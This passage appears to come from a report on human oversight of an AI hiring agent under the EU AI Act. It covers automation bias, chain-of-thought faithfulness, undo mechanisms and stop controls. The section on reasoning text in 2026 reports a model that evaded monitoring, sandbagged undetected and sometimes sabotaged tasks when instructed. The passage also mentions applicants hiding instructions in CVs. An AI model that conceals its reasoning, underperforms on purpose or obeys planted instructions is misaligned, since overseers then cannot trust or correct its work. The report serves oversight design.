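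The alarm is also slow to detect small changes. If the escalation rate rose permanently from 8% to 11%, the daily count would reach 28 on only about one day in nine. Adding up five days at a time, for a total of 1,000 applications, lowers the limit to about 10.6%. If the true rate were 11%, the observed weekly rate would exceed that limit in roughly two weeks out of three.

A problem confined to a small group can be hard to see in the total. If the agent receives ten scanned CVs a day and begins to escalate six of them instead of one, the daily total rises from 16 to 21, well below 28. A separate weekly count of escalated scans would make the change obvious, because it would rise from five to 30.

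The alarm's biggest gap is that it counts only the applications the agent escalates. If an update raises the error rate from 4% to 9% and the agent makes the new errors without escalating them, the count may not change. The rate at which recruiters overturn recommendations is a better sign, but it can fall simply because they have started approving out of habit.

A more dependable check is to have a recruiter judge ten randomly chosen applications a day without seeing the agent's recommendation. If the recruiter is always right, a 4% error rate would produce about eight disagreements in a month of 200 reviews. The same three-standard-deviation rule would trigger an alarm at 17 disagreements. If the true error rate were 9%, the count would reach 17 in about two months out of three. At three minutes each, the reviews take ten hours a month.

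## Helping overseers to interpret outputs and not over-rely on them

Error rates and alarms concern the agent's work as a whole, but a recruiter at the approval gate has about three minutes to review a single application and a recommendation to reject it. The software company has to help her interpret that recommendation correctly (Article 14(4)(c)) and stay aware that she may rely on it too much (Article 14(4)(b)).

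These duties can conflict. A fluent explanation makes a recommendation easier to interpret, but it can also make a wrong recommendation easier to accept.

### How people respond to wrong recommendations

The evidence closest to recruitment comes from a University of Washington experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). For each of four vacancies, people in the United States had four minutes to choose three of five applicants to interview. Four of the CVs were about equally good. Names and association memberships indicated that two of these belonged to white men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth CV was plainly unsuitable. For three of the vacancies, participants also saw recommendations that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's.

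Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they received no recommendations or balanced ones. When the system recommended only the white candidates for high-status jobs, participants had a 90% probability of choosing more white than non-white candidates, compared with 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. Participants also almost exactly followed a milder bias, which the researchers based on the preferences of real language models. With this bias, the system favoured white candidates for high-status jobs 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

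Scepticism did little to stop participants from following the system's recommendations. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the system recommended only non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no significant difference.

The analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 decisions, but the participants came from a general online panel, not from HR departments. The researchers also discarded 345 of the original 2,300 decisions because the participant had picked the unsuitable candidate, so some people were probably reading in a hurry. More importantly, the other four candidates were equally good, so following the system never meant hiring somebody worse. People may have used the recommendation to break a tie. The experiment is strong evidence that reviewers don't correct a bias that runs through many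 decisions, but weaker evidence that they would reject a clearly better applicant on the software's recommendation. The researchers, writing for the research institute Brookings, conclude that rules requiring a human in the loop do not adequately address the problem.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that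 contained them, they lowered those scores by about 28 points on average. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

The trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not how either group compares with physicians who had no advice. Its error rate was also far above the agent's 4%. A physician who sees errors in half the cases has plenty of reasons to become suspicious, whereas a recruiter sees, on average, 24 good recommendations for every bad one.

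Experience reduces over-reliance on AI outputs but does not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the product look credible. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. For inexperienced radiologists, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

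A software company could perhaps satisfy the wording of point (b) with a training course and a warning banner. But the physicians had taken a course, and many of the people choosing applicants had doubts, yet they still followed bad advice. Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective, so the company should also design the screen to make errors easier to see.

Training can include practice in catching errors. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce some wrong outputs so that the employer can see whether overseers catch them. A recruiter who mistakenly approves the rejection of a qualified applicant in such a test will probably remember it better than a slide about automation bias. The mode should work only in a test environment, because in live use a planted error could lead to a wrong decision about a real applicant.

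### Four aids to interpretation

The company could offer recruiters four kinds of help with a single output:

| Aid | How it works | What the model provider must supply | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source links | The agent attaches a quotation to each claim, and ordinary software finds the passage in the file | Nothing | That the passage exists, but not that the agent read it correctly |
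| Chain of thought | The model writes text before it recommends or acts | The full text, or a summary | That the model produced this text, but not that the text lists everything that affected the result |
| Confidence | The model states a figure, or software calculates one | Token probabilities for one method, nothing for the others | How often recommendations with that figure were right in tests |
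| Internal analysis | Specialists measure and alter the model's intermediate calculations | Access to the model's internals | That a particular factor affected the result in the cases tested |

Article 14(4)(c) doesn't prescribe any of these. It mentions the tools and methods "available", and internal analysis isn't available to most companies that rent a closed model. An authority might still ask why a company chose a model that doesn't allow it, so the risk analysis should include the reasons.

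### Links to the source passage

The agent's software already checks that each quotation appears in the application. A link also opens the CV at that passage, so the recruiter can read the lines around it. This matters because people defer more to outputs that are hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues asked people to think aloud while using a language model, then studied the features that seemed to influence them. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also reduced over-reliance, but they help only readers who notice them.

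A later experiment found that links to sources carry a risk. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

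Physicians abandoned correct answers mostly when a source seemed to support the model's mistake. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the misleading sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may have been harder to begin with.

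The results of the two studies are compatible, because a link helps when following it reveals that the passage doesn't back the claim, but makes the mistake more persuasive when the passage appears to back it. For example, the agent might quote "team leader, 2019 to 2023" from a CV whose next line reads "deputising during holidays". The quotation is genuine, so a recruiter who sees only those words will probably accept it. The screen should therefore show several lines of context without requiring a click.

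Links also don't show what the agent ignored. It could reject an applicant for lack of experience, accurately quoting passages about two of her jobs but overlooking a third.

### Confidence figures

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. This needs no special access, but the figure is itself generated text, and "90% confident" doesn't mean that the recommendation is right nine times out of ten. The software could also use token probabilities, or repeat the run and count how often the recommendation changes. Token probabilities are less informative when the model writes out its reasoning first. That reasoning may largely determine the final word, so "reject" could have a probability of 99% even if a second run would produce different reasoning and end in "invite".

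Whatever the method, the company has to compare the confidence figures with the correct answers in its test set. A 4% error rate means 59 errors in 1,475 applications. Suppose 75 of the applications have low confidence figures, and 14 of those recommendations are wrong, an error rate of about 19%. Recruiters should read these applications with particular care. But the other 1,400 contain 45 errors, more than three-quarters of the total. If recruiters check less carefully whenever the figure is high, the confidence display could do more harm than good.

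One randomised trial supports showing overseers a model's benchmark accuracy and a confidence rating for each output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, plus a numerical confidence rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

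The software company could copy this without help from its model provider, although it would need access to three other models and permission to send them applicants' data. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Researchers also inserted the trial's errors themselves, and other models may catch those more easily than the mistakes that language models tend to share. For example, if all four models undervalue applicants with career breaks, the light will still be green.

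The software could instead withhold the recommendation when confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding also increased false negatives. In recruitment, a false negative would be a suitable applicant whom the recruiter turns down. Recruiters may take a missing recommendation as a bad sign, so the screen should show that the software withheld it and explain why.

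### Analysing the model's internals

Internal analysis examines the numbers a model calculates while it processes a text. Suppose the company wants to know whether an applicant's age affects the recommendation even when the CV doesn't state it. Specialists could run 2,000 CVs from people of known age through the model, record the intermediate numbers, and train a small program to predict age from those numbers. If the program succeeds, the model's calculations contain information about age. To test whether the recommendations depend on that information, they would alter the numbers so that the program can no longer predict age, then see whether the recommendations change.

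This method could detect influences that never appear in the model's text. But it needs an open-weight model or the model provider's cooperation, and each analysis covers only the factor somebody thought to look for. It suits engineers working before release rather than a recruiter who has only three minutes.

The company can get some of the same information by changing the application instead of the model. AESIA recommends counterfactuals, which show how a different input would have changed the output. If the agent rejects an applicant for lacking a forklift licence, the software can add a licence to a copy of the CV and run both versions ten times each with all actions switched off. If the agent rejects the original nine times and the altered copy twice, the licence mattered. If it rejects both nine times, either the stated reason wasn't the real one or some other reason was sufficient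 on its own. Running every application twenty times would be too expensive, but a recruiter could request the test for a disputed case.

### What the chain of thought leaves out

The chain of thought may not mention every factor that affected the agent's recommendation. It looks like the most direct way to meet point (c) because it reads like an account of how the agent reached that recommendation. The text does affect the result, since the model calculates each new fragment from everything before it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that it reflects what influenced the answer.

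Researchers usually test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers where it does.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biased prompts could change a model's answers without its explanations mentioning the bias. In one case, the prompt included an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Models have changed a great deal since then, and many are now trained to write long chains of thought.

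In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that its researchers planted six kinds of hint in questions from two standard tests. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation did not indicate that it was complete. When further training made the models use hints more often, their chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

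Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of what counts as mentioning a hint. Even on the same texts, one automated judge gave an overall rate of 69.7% and another method gave 82.6%. A company therefore shouldn't copy a faithfulness rate from a paper into its instructions for use as if it were a fixed property of the model.

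The differences between kinds of hint matter more for recruitment. The chain of thought was most likely to mention a hint that came from unauthorised access to the answers (79.4%), compared with 53.9% for an expert's opinion and 35.5% for an answer the model had supposedly given before. The recruitment agent reads notes from earlier runs and could easily come across a hiring manager's comment about an applicant. If either influences its recommendation, the chain of thought may well not mention it.

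An explanation that the model writes after its reasoning may leave out even more than the reasoning does. In a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A company that receives only the final answer, or a summary of the reasoning, can't assume that it is as complete as the full reasoning text.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions too, not just on artificial multiple-choice questions with planted hints. One sign it looked for was a model giving the same answer to logically contradictory questions but using different arguments to justify it. Models trained to reason did better than others, but not perfectly.

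### Reasoning text in 2026

Chains of thought may be getting less useful to overseers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its chain of thought is less able to detect the behaviour they are looking for. OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model's safety documentation describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial" (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

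These findings come mostly from tests in which somebody told the model to hide something. OpenAI also reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Nobody at the software company would tell the agent to conceal its reasoning, but an applicant might try to by adding a line to the hidden instructions in his CV.

Future models could be even harder to monitor. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about safety incidents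 and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The software company should therefore avoid a screen that stops working if the reasoning text disappears.

### What to tell recruiters about it

The company can tell recruiters that the model wrote this text before its recommendation, that the text may contain mistakes worth checking, and that it may leave out things that affected the result. The company shouldn't label the text "Why the agent rejected this applicant". It also shouldn't tell recruiters, or say in reply to a discrimination complaint, that age played no part just because the text doesn't mention it.

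There is still a good case for keeping the reasoning text. If it reads "the applicant is 58 and may retire soon", somebody should investigate, whether or not that sentence determined the recommendation. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that reasoning text can be very useful for monitoring even if it is an imperfect record, as long as it correlates with the behaviour that matters. OpenAI still monitors chains of thought internally and calls keeping them monitorable a core goal, but adds that developers also need other auditing methods.

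As a rough calculation, suppose age improperly changes 40 recommendations a month, and the text mentions age in 25% of those cases, independently of one another. Software that searched every text would find about ten. The chance of finding none would be 0.75⁴⁰, or about one in 100,000, so the company would almost certainly discover the problem within a month. If the text mentioned age in only 2% of cases, the chance of finding none would be 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%. The search could easily miss the problem, so the company also needs tests that don't depend on the text.

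This suggests giving the text to software and engineers first, and to recruiters only when a search has flagged something. Recruiters can reject reasoning that is visibly bad. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected an agent's reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained invented facts, and in 49 of those cases they also marked down its final output. The danger is reasoning that sounds plausible but is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented to them, although the explanations contained errors.

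### A review screen for the recruitment agent

Suppose an employer is hiring a warehouse shift supervisor, and the agent recommends rejecting one applicant. The main part of the recruiter's screen could look like this:

| Criterion in the job description | Quoted evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Two years leading a team | "Acting team leader, May 2021 to August 2022" (CV, page 2) | About eight months |
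| Forklift licence | "Working towards forklift licence" (CV, page 1) | A licence or a test date |
| Good spoken German | "German: fluent" (CV, page 1) | Nothing; the employer does not ask for a certificate |
| Available for night shifts | None found in the CV or cover letter | Any statement either way; ask the applicant |

Each quotation opens the document at the quoted passage, with the surrounding lines visible. The last column separates evidence that an applicant falls short from a lack of evidence, a distinction that a fluent paragraph can easily blur. For example, this applicant hasn't mentioned night shifts, but she hasn't refused them either.

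The recruiter doesn't see this table or the recommendation straight away:

1. She opens the application and sees the job description, the applicant's documents and a question about one required criterion, such as whether the CV shows two years of leading a team.
2. She answers yes, no or unclear, and the software saves the answer.
3. The screen then shows the table, the recommendation and the agent's position for the applicant in the ranking. It highlights any difference between her answer and the agent's.
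4. She approves the recommendation, changes it or refuses it, and selects the criterion that decided the matter for her.

If the question adds 30 seconds to each review, the employer will need 33 hours a month on top of the 200. The actual increase may be smaller, because the recruiter has to read that part of the CV anyway. The software shouldn't always ask about the criterion on which the agent based a rejection, or recruiters will learn to treat the question as a hint. It could ask about that criterion half the time and about another, chosen at random, the rest of the time.

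The screen does not show a score without an explanation. A score of 71 alone does not show what the applicant lacks, and it may lead recruiters to prefer her to someone with 69, although another run might reverse their order. If the employer wants a ranking, the screen can show which criteria separate each applicant from the next. It should show applicants as tied when no criterion separates them.

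The evidence for these features is uneven:

| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Links to quoted passages | Kim and colleagues found less over-reliance on wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues found more deference when a source wrongly seemed to support the answer. |
| Traffic light from other models, with a general accuracy figure | One randomised trial of 72 physicians found a gain of 7.6 points for the two together. |
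| The recruiter's own check first | Plausible, but no clear evidence that it beats seeing the recommendation first. |
| A list of what is missing | No direct test in these experiments. |
| No bare score | No direct test in these experiments. |

The physicians in the dermatology experiment gave their own answers first and became more accurate, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the model's answer from the start. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, so the trial doesn't settle which order is better. Checking first still seems worth 30 seconds, because it leaves a record of what the recruiter thought before the agent could influence her. The company can find out whether checking first works when it tests the screen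 on recruiters before release.

The traffic light has better evidence behind it, but it is also the feature most likely to encourage haste, because overseers may take a green light to mean they can stop reading. The company could sensibly show only amber and red, but the trial tested the complete traffic light with its numerical rating, so the 7.6-point gain would not be evidence for the altered version.

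## Letting overseers override and reverse what the system did

A recruiter who disagrees with a recommendation can ignore it. If the software has already acted on it, she also has to deal with the changes it made to a calendar, database or inbox. Article 14(4)(d) covers both situations: overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

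The word "output" could cover the rejection email as well as the decision in the employer's records. The Act's definition of an AI system, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* quotes, gives content and decisions as examples of outputs, and a rejection email is arguably both. On a narrower reading, reversing the output only means changing "reject" to "invite" in the records. The broader reading better suits the purpose of oversight, since correcting the records wouldn't help an applicant who has already read the rejection.

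*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) objects, as *Regulating AI Agents* does, that some actions cannot be undone. But if the software company lets its agent send emails immediately, it can hardly use their irreversibility as an excuse, because it could have delayed sending them.

### What each verb requires

The Act doesn't define the four verbs, but their ordinary meanings suggest what the recruitment agent's software should offer:

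- Not using the system means that a recruiter handles an application herself. She needs a control that takes it out of the agent's queue, and a way to do the work by hand.
- Disregarding an output means deciding without it. The software should accept her decision without making her respond to the agent's recommendation first.
- Overriding an output means replacing it. Every later step has to use her decision and not the agent's.
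- Reversing an output means undoing what has already followed from it, which is the hardest of the four to build.

The manual route has to be practical as well as available. If handling an application by hand takes 12 minutes, a recruiter who takes four a day away from the agent spends 48 minutes on them, and she will probably stop taking them if she also has to retype the applicants' details. Handling all 200 daily applications by hand would take 40 hours, or a day's work for five full-time recruiters, so the employer also needs a plan for days when nobody can use the agent, such as extending closing dates. The software should not sort candidates by the agent's score alone, because applicants assessed by hand have no score and could end up at the bottom of the list.

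### Delaying the effect

Actions are easiest to reverse before they take effect. At the approval gate, the agent has only drafted the message, so a recruiter who doesn't approve a rejection has nothing to undo. But she may approve a rejection and discover her mistake the next day.

A hold period gives her time to change her mind. After she approves the rejection, the software schedules the email for two working days later. Any authorised recruiter can cancel it before then, and the agent has no permission to shorten the wait. Just before sending, the software checks that the decision still stands and that the applicant hasn't submitted anything new. The delay should be counted in working days because, with a simple 48-hour delay, a rejection approved on Friday afternoon would go out on Sunday, when nobody is at work.

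The right length for the hold depends on how quickly the employer's checks find mistakes. At 3,400 rejections a month, or 170 per working day, a two-day hold keeps about 340 emails in the queue. Suppose a model update causes errors from Monday morning, and a weekly test reveals them on Friday evening. The software would have sent about 510 rejections from Monday to Wednesday, but recruiters could still stop the 340 from Thursday and Friday. If a daily alarm revealed the errors on Monday evening, recruiters could stop all 170 of that day's rejections.

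Applicants wait two days longer for bad news, which seems a minor drawback. Invitations need a shorter hold or none, because candidates need time to prepare and the employer can correct a wrong interview time more easily than a wrong rejection. Recruiters may approve less carefully if they expect a colleague to catch their mistakes. If nobody checks the queue, the hold delays the harm without preventing it.

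The software can use a staging copy for changes to records. The agent edits a copy of the shortlist, a recruiter compares it with the live one, and the software transfers the changes she accepts. If someone has edited the live shortlist in the meantime, the software must show her the conflict. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a similar buffer, which holds reversible changes in memory until the operation succeeds and passes an audit.

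The software can also save the old value whenever the agent changes a field. This works well for notes that only the agent edits, but badly for anything that several people change. If the company restored Monday's interview calendar to remove one wrong booking, it would also delete every booking recruiters made on Tuesday.

### Compensating actions

Database researchers dealt with the same difficulty in airline bookings. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a customer who reserves several seats and pauses after each one. A database normally treats such a job as one transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. It often locks the affected records until the job ends, so other customers would have to wait.

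They proposed splitting the job into smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, that take effect one at a time, and pairing these with compensating transactions, C₁, C₂ and so on. They called the whole sequence a saga. The system guarantees that it will either complete all the steps or, if it has to abandon the saga after step j, have run:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

To compensate for a seat reservation, the system subtracts one from the current number of reservations. It can't restore the earlier number, because other customers may have booked or cancelled since. In the recruitment example, the software might reserve an interview slot, book a room and then fail to reach the interviewer's calendar. It would cancel the room and then release the slot, without changing anyone else's bookings.

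A compensating action can fail too. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing an alternative version of the code, or having a programmer repair the fault by hand, which they admit is inelegant but practical. The agent's software therefore has to alert somebody when a compensation fails. Some compensations are only approximate. They suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem, and for a cheque by asking the bank to stop payment. They accept that there may be no remedy for a missile that has been fired.

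### Undo for language-model agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check the code that will produce it. Their software, GoEX, therefore carries out the actions that a language model generates and then lets the user keep or undo them.

GoEX offers two ways to undo changes to databases and files. With reversal, the model writes an operation that undoes the original one, and GoEX tests both in an isolated environment. With versioning, a database holds the change back until the user confirms it, and Git, a version-tracking program, does the equivalent for files. Versioning can guarantee the undo but slows the database down. Reversal lets other users keep working, but it works only if the model writes the right operation.

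For online services such as messaging, GoEX keeps a table of actions and how to reverse them. If an action is missing, the model suggests a way to reverse it, and GoEX records whether the suggestion worked. This design allows the model to be wrong once. In recruitment, a single mistake may cancel the wrong person's interview, so the software company should fill in the table itself, which GoEX also allows.

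Where undo isn't possible, GoEX relies on damage confinement, which restricts the agent's permissions to limit the worst it could do. Patil and colleagues describe a design but don't measure how often its undo works.

Later systems borrowed more directly from sagas. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM generates compensating actions when it constructs the workflow, while STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software for compensation, which logs every tool call the agent makes. If a call fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

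In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, SagaLLM in one, and agents without a recovery system in none. With GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are very few, and RAC relied on a language model to find the compensating actions, which a company can instead specify itself. Even so, the software company should test its undo function before promising it to recruiters.

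RAC also doesn't quite do what Article 14(4)(d) requires. It responds to errors, but a recruiter may want to overturn a rejection that the software processed without error. It also rolls back everything, which in recruitment could include a sound check of the applicant's qualifications. Many systems offer even less. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

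### Where an overturned result survives

When a recruiter overturns a rejection, the old result may remain in several places. The agent may have saved a note that the applicant lacks leadership experience, and may read it when she applies for another job. A later step may have given her place on the shortlist to someone else. A second agent that suggests past applicants for new vacancies may have recorded her as unsuitable, and the HR database may have copied the rejection overnight.

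*Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) finds that no database system re-evaluates dependent facts when one fact changes, and that agent memory systems don't either. The software company has to build this itself, by recording what each note, summary and action is based on when the agent creates it. The software can then use these records to find everything that came from the overturned recommendation.

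Deleting everything it finds would also remove items that are still valid. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) points out that only some of the items connected to an invalid one need revision. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) keeps a conclusion if independent evidence supports it. For example, if the agent noted from the CV that an applicant has no forklift licence, that note is still true after a recruiter overturns the rejection.

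Whether to reverse some consequences is a matter of policy. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give the example of a customer who returns goods after the sale has triggered an order to the supplier and put him on a mailing list. The shop has to decide whether to cancel the order and remove his name. Similarly, the employer should decide in advance whether it will ever withdraw an interview invitation from a candidate who took a wrongly rejected applicant's place, though adding an interview would usually be fairer.

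A workable procedure for the recruitment agent would be:

1. Stop any pending email or action that depends on the old decision. This comes first, so that a fault in a later step can't let the rejection go out.
2. Record the new decision and mark the old one as overturned, without deleting it.
3. Follow the links to find every dependent item, including those in other agents and connected databases.
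4. Sort the items by type. *MemTX* (2026) withdraws beliefs, quarantines summaries and shared copies until it can rebuild them, and marks actions for compensation if they are reversible. It records other actions as irreversible. The software should also keep whatever has independent support.
5. Show the recruiter the planned changes. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a preview that marks effects the software can't compensate for, so that users don't assume everything is reversible.
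6. Carry out the changes, asking for separate approval if one affects another candidate.
7. Check the result in each connected system's own records, and alert a named person if anything failed.

The procedure should leave one log entry that links to the original run. In addition to the details logged for every intervention, the entry should give the reason for the change and list every item the software found, what happened to each one, and any failures that still need fixing.

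This only finds links that the software recorded. *TRACE* (2026) uses a model to look for unrecorded links and then verify them, but doesn't guarantee to find them all. Most of what the recruitment agent writes concerns one applicant, so searching the connected systems for her application number should find most of the missing items, though not the effects on other candidates.

### A rejection overturned on the second day

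Suppose that at 10:00 on Monday a recruiter approves the rejection of the applicant for warehouse shift supervisor because her CV shows 16 months of leading a team instead of the required two years. The software schedules the rejection email for 10:00 on Wednesday. At 15:00 on Tuesday, a colleague judging a random sample of applications reads her cover letter, which mentions another year in charge of a night crew. He overturns the rejection before the email is sent and decides to ask about her forklift test at an interview.

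| Record | Before the override | After the override |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing email | Rejection, due on Wednesday at 10:00 | Cancelled, with a draft invitation awaiting approval |
| Decision in the applicant tracking system | Reject | Interview, with the rejection still visible as overturned |
| Agent's note on leadership | "Less than two years" | Withdrawn, with the colleague's finding and a link to the cover letter in its place |
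| Agent's note on the forklift licence | "No licence yet" | The same, because the CV supports it |
| Shortlist | Without the applicant | Rebuilt to include her |
| Last free interview slot | Open until the final hold ends | Reserved for her |
| Agent that suggests past applicants | Lists her as unsuitable | Has the new decision and a rebuilt summary |
| HR database and weekly report | Count one more rejection | Corrected, with a note in the next report |
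| Deletion date for her application | Six months after the rejection | Suspended until there is a final decision |

With a hold period, the spare interview slot has to stay open until the final hold ends, not just until the last review.

### When the email has already arrived

If the software had emailed the rejection on Monday morning, the colleague could still correct the employer's records on Tuesday, but the applicant might have accepted another job by then. He could phone her, explain the mistake, apologise and offer an interview. If somebody else already had the job, the employer could only offer redress, such as an interview for the next suitable vacancy. The log should list the email as irreversible even if she accepts the apology. Otherwise, the employer's figures will overstate how easily its mistakes can be undone.

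*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies sent emails as compensable, because the sender can send a correction, while *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* classifies them as irreversible. The right label depends on the message. A correction can fully make up for a wrong room number, but not for a rejection that led somebody to take another job. The company should therefore classify each kind of message separately instead of giving the email tool a single label. Even a compensable action can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it, as *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes.

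If nobody can reverse an action, the company can either have a person approve it beforehand or remove the agent's ability to take it. Rejections need approval, because there are 3,400 a month and sending them is part of the agent's job. Removing the ability makes more sense for permanently deleting applications. If the employer needs ten deletions a month and each takes a minute by hand, letting the agent do them would save ten minutes a month but put every application at risk.

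The company also needs a rule for tools that nobody has classified. Perera and colleagues designed RAC to assume that a tool has no side effects if RAC can't find a compensating action for it, because an error message for every harmless operation would disrupt normal use, but they acknowledge that this is a simplification. A high-risk system is safer with the opposite default, where the agent can't use a new tool until somebody has established what it changes and how to reverse it.

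## Building a stop that leaves the system in a safe state

Overturning decisions one by one is too slow if the agent itself has gone wrong, for instance by booking interviews for the wrong vacancy. For such cases, Article 14(4)(e) requires that overseers can intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Read literally, the "or" would let a provider offer a way to intervene in the system without a way to stop it. AESIA's guide is stricter. It calls for a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately, whatever its level of autonomy, and a plan for keeping the employer's work going. That seems right for an agent that changes other people's calendars, and a provider would have trouble justifying the omission of a stop.

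The Act doesn't define a safe state. A workable definition is a condition in which the halted system causes no further harm and leaves no unfinished work that would cause harm. The Act also doesn't specify who may stop the system, on what evidence, or when it may start again. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when to resume. The software company therefore has to decide these points itself.

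### Four levels of stop

If the only button halts everything, a recruiter who is worried about one application has to choose between interrupting all the others and doing nothing. The recruitment agent needs at least four levels of stop:

- **Pause one run.** The agent takes no further action on one application, and a recruiter can let it continue later.
- **Halt all runs.** The agent stops work on every application in progress.
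- **Withdraw credentials.** The agent loses the passwords and digital keys that let it use the calendar, the applicant tracking system and other services.
- **Disable schedules and triggers.** New applications and timers no longer start runs. Without this level, the agent could halt at 10:00 and start again at 10:02, when the next application arrives.

Machine builders faced a similar choice long ago. Perez uses IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, to show that there are different kinds of stop. The standard defines three categories. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

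| Level | Closest machine stop | When a recruiter might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one run | Category 2 | The agent seems to have misread a CV |
| Halt all runs | Category 2, or category 1 if the agent then loses its credentials | The share of rejections has doubled since yesterday |
| Withdraw credentials at once | Category 0 | The agent is looking up other candidates' details for no reason |
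| Disable schedules and triggers | None, but it resembles a padlock on the main switch | After any halt of all runs |

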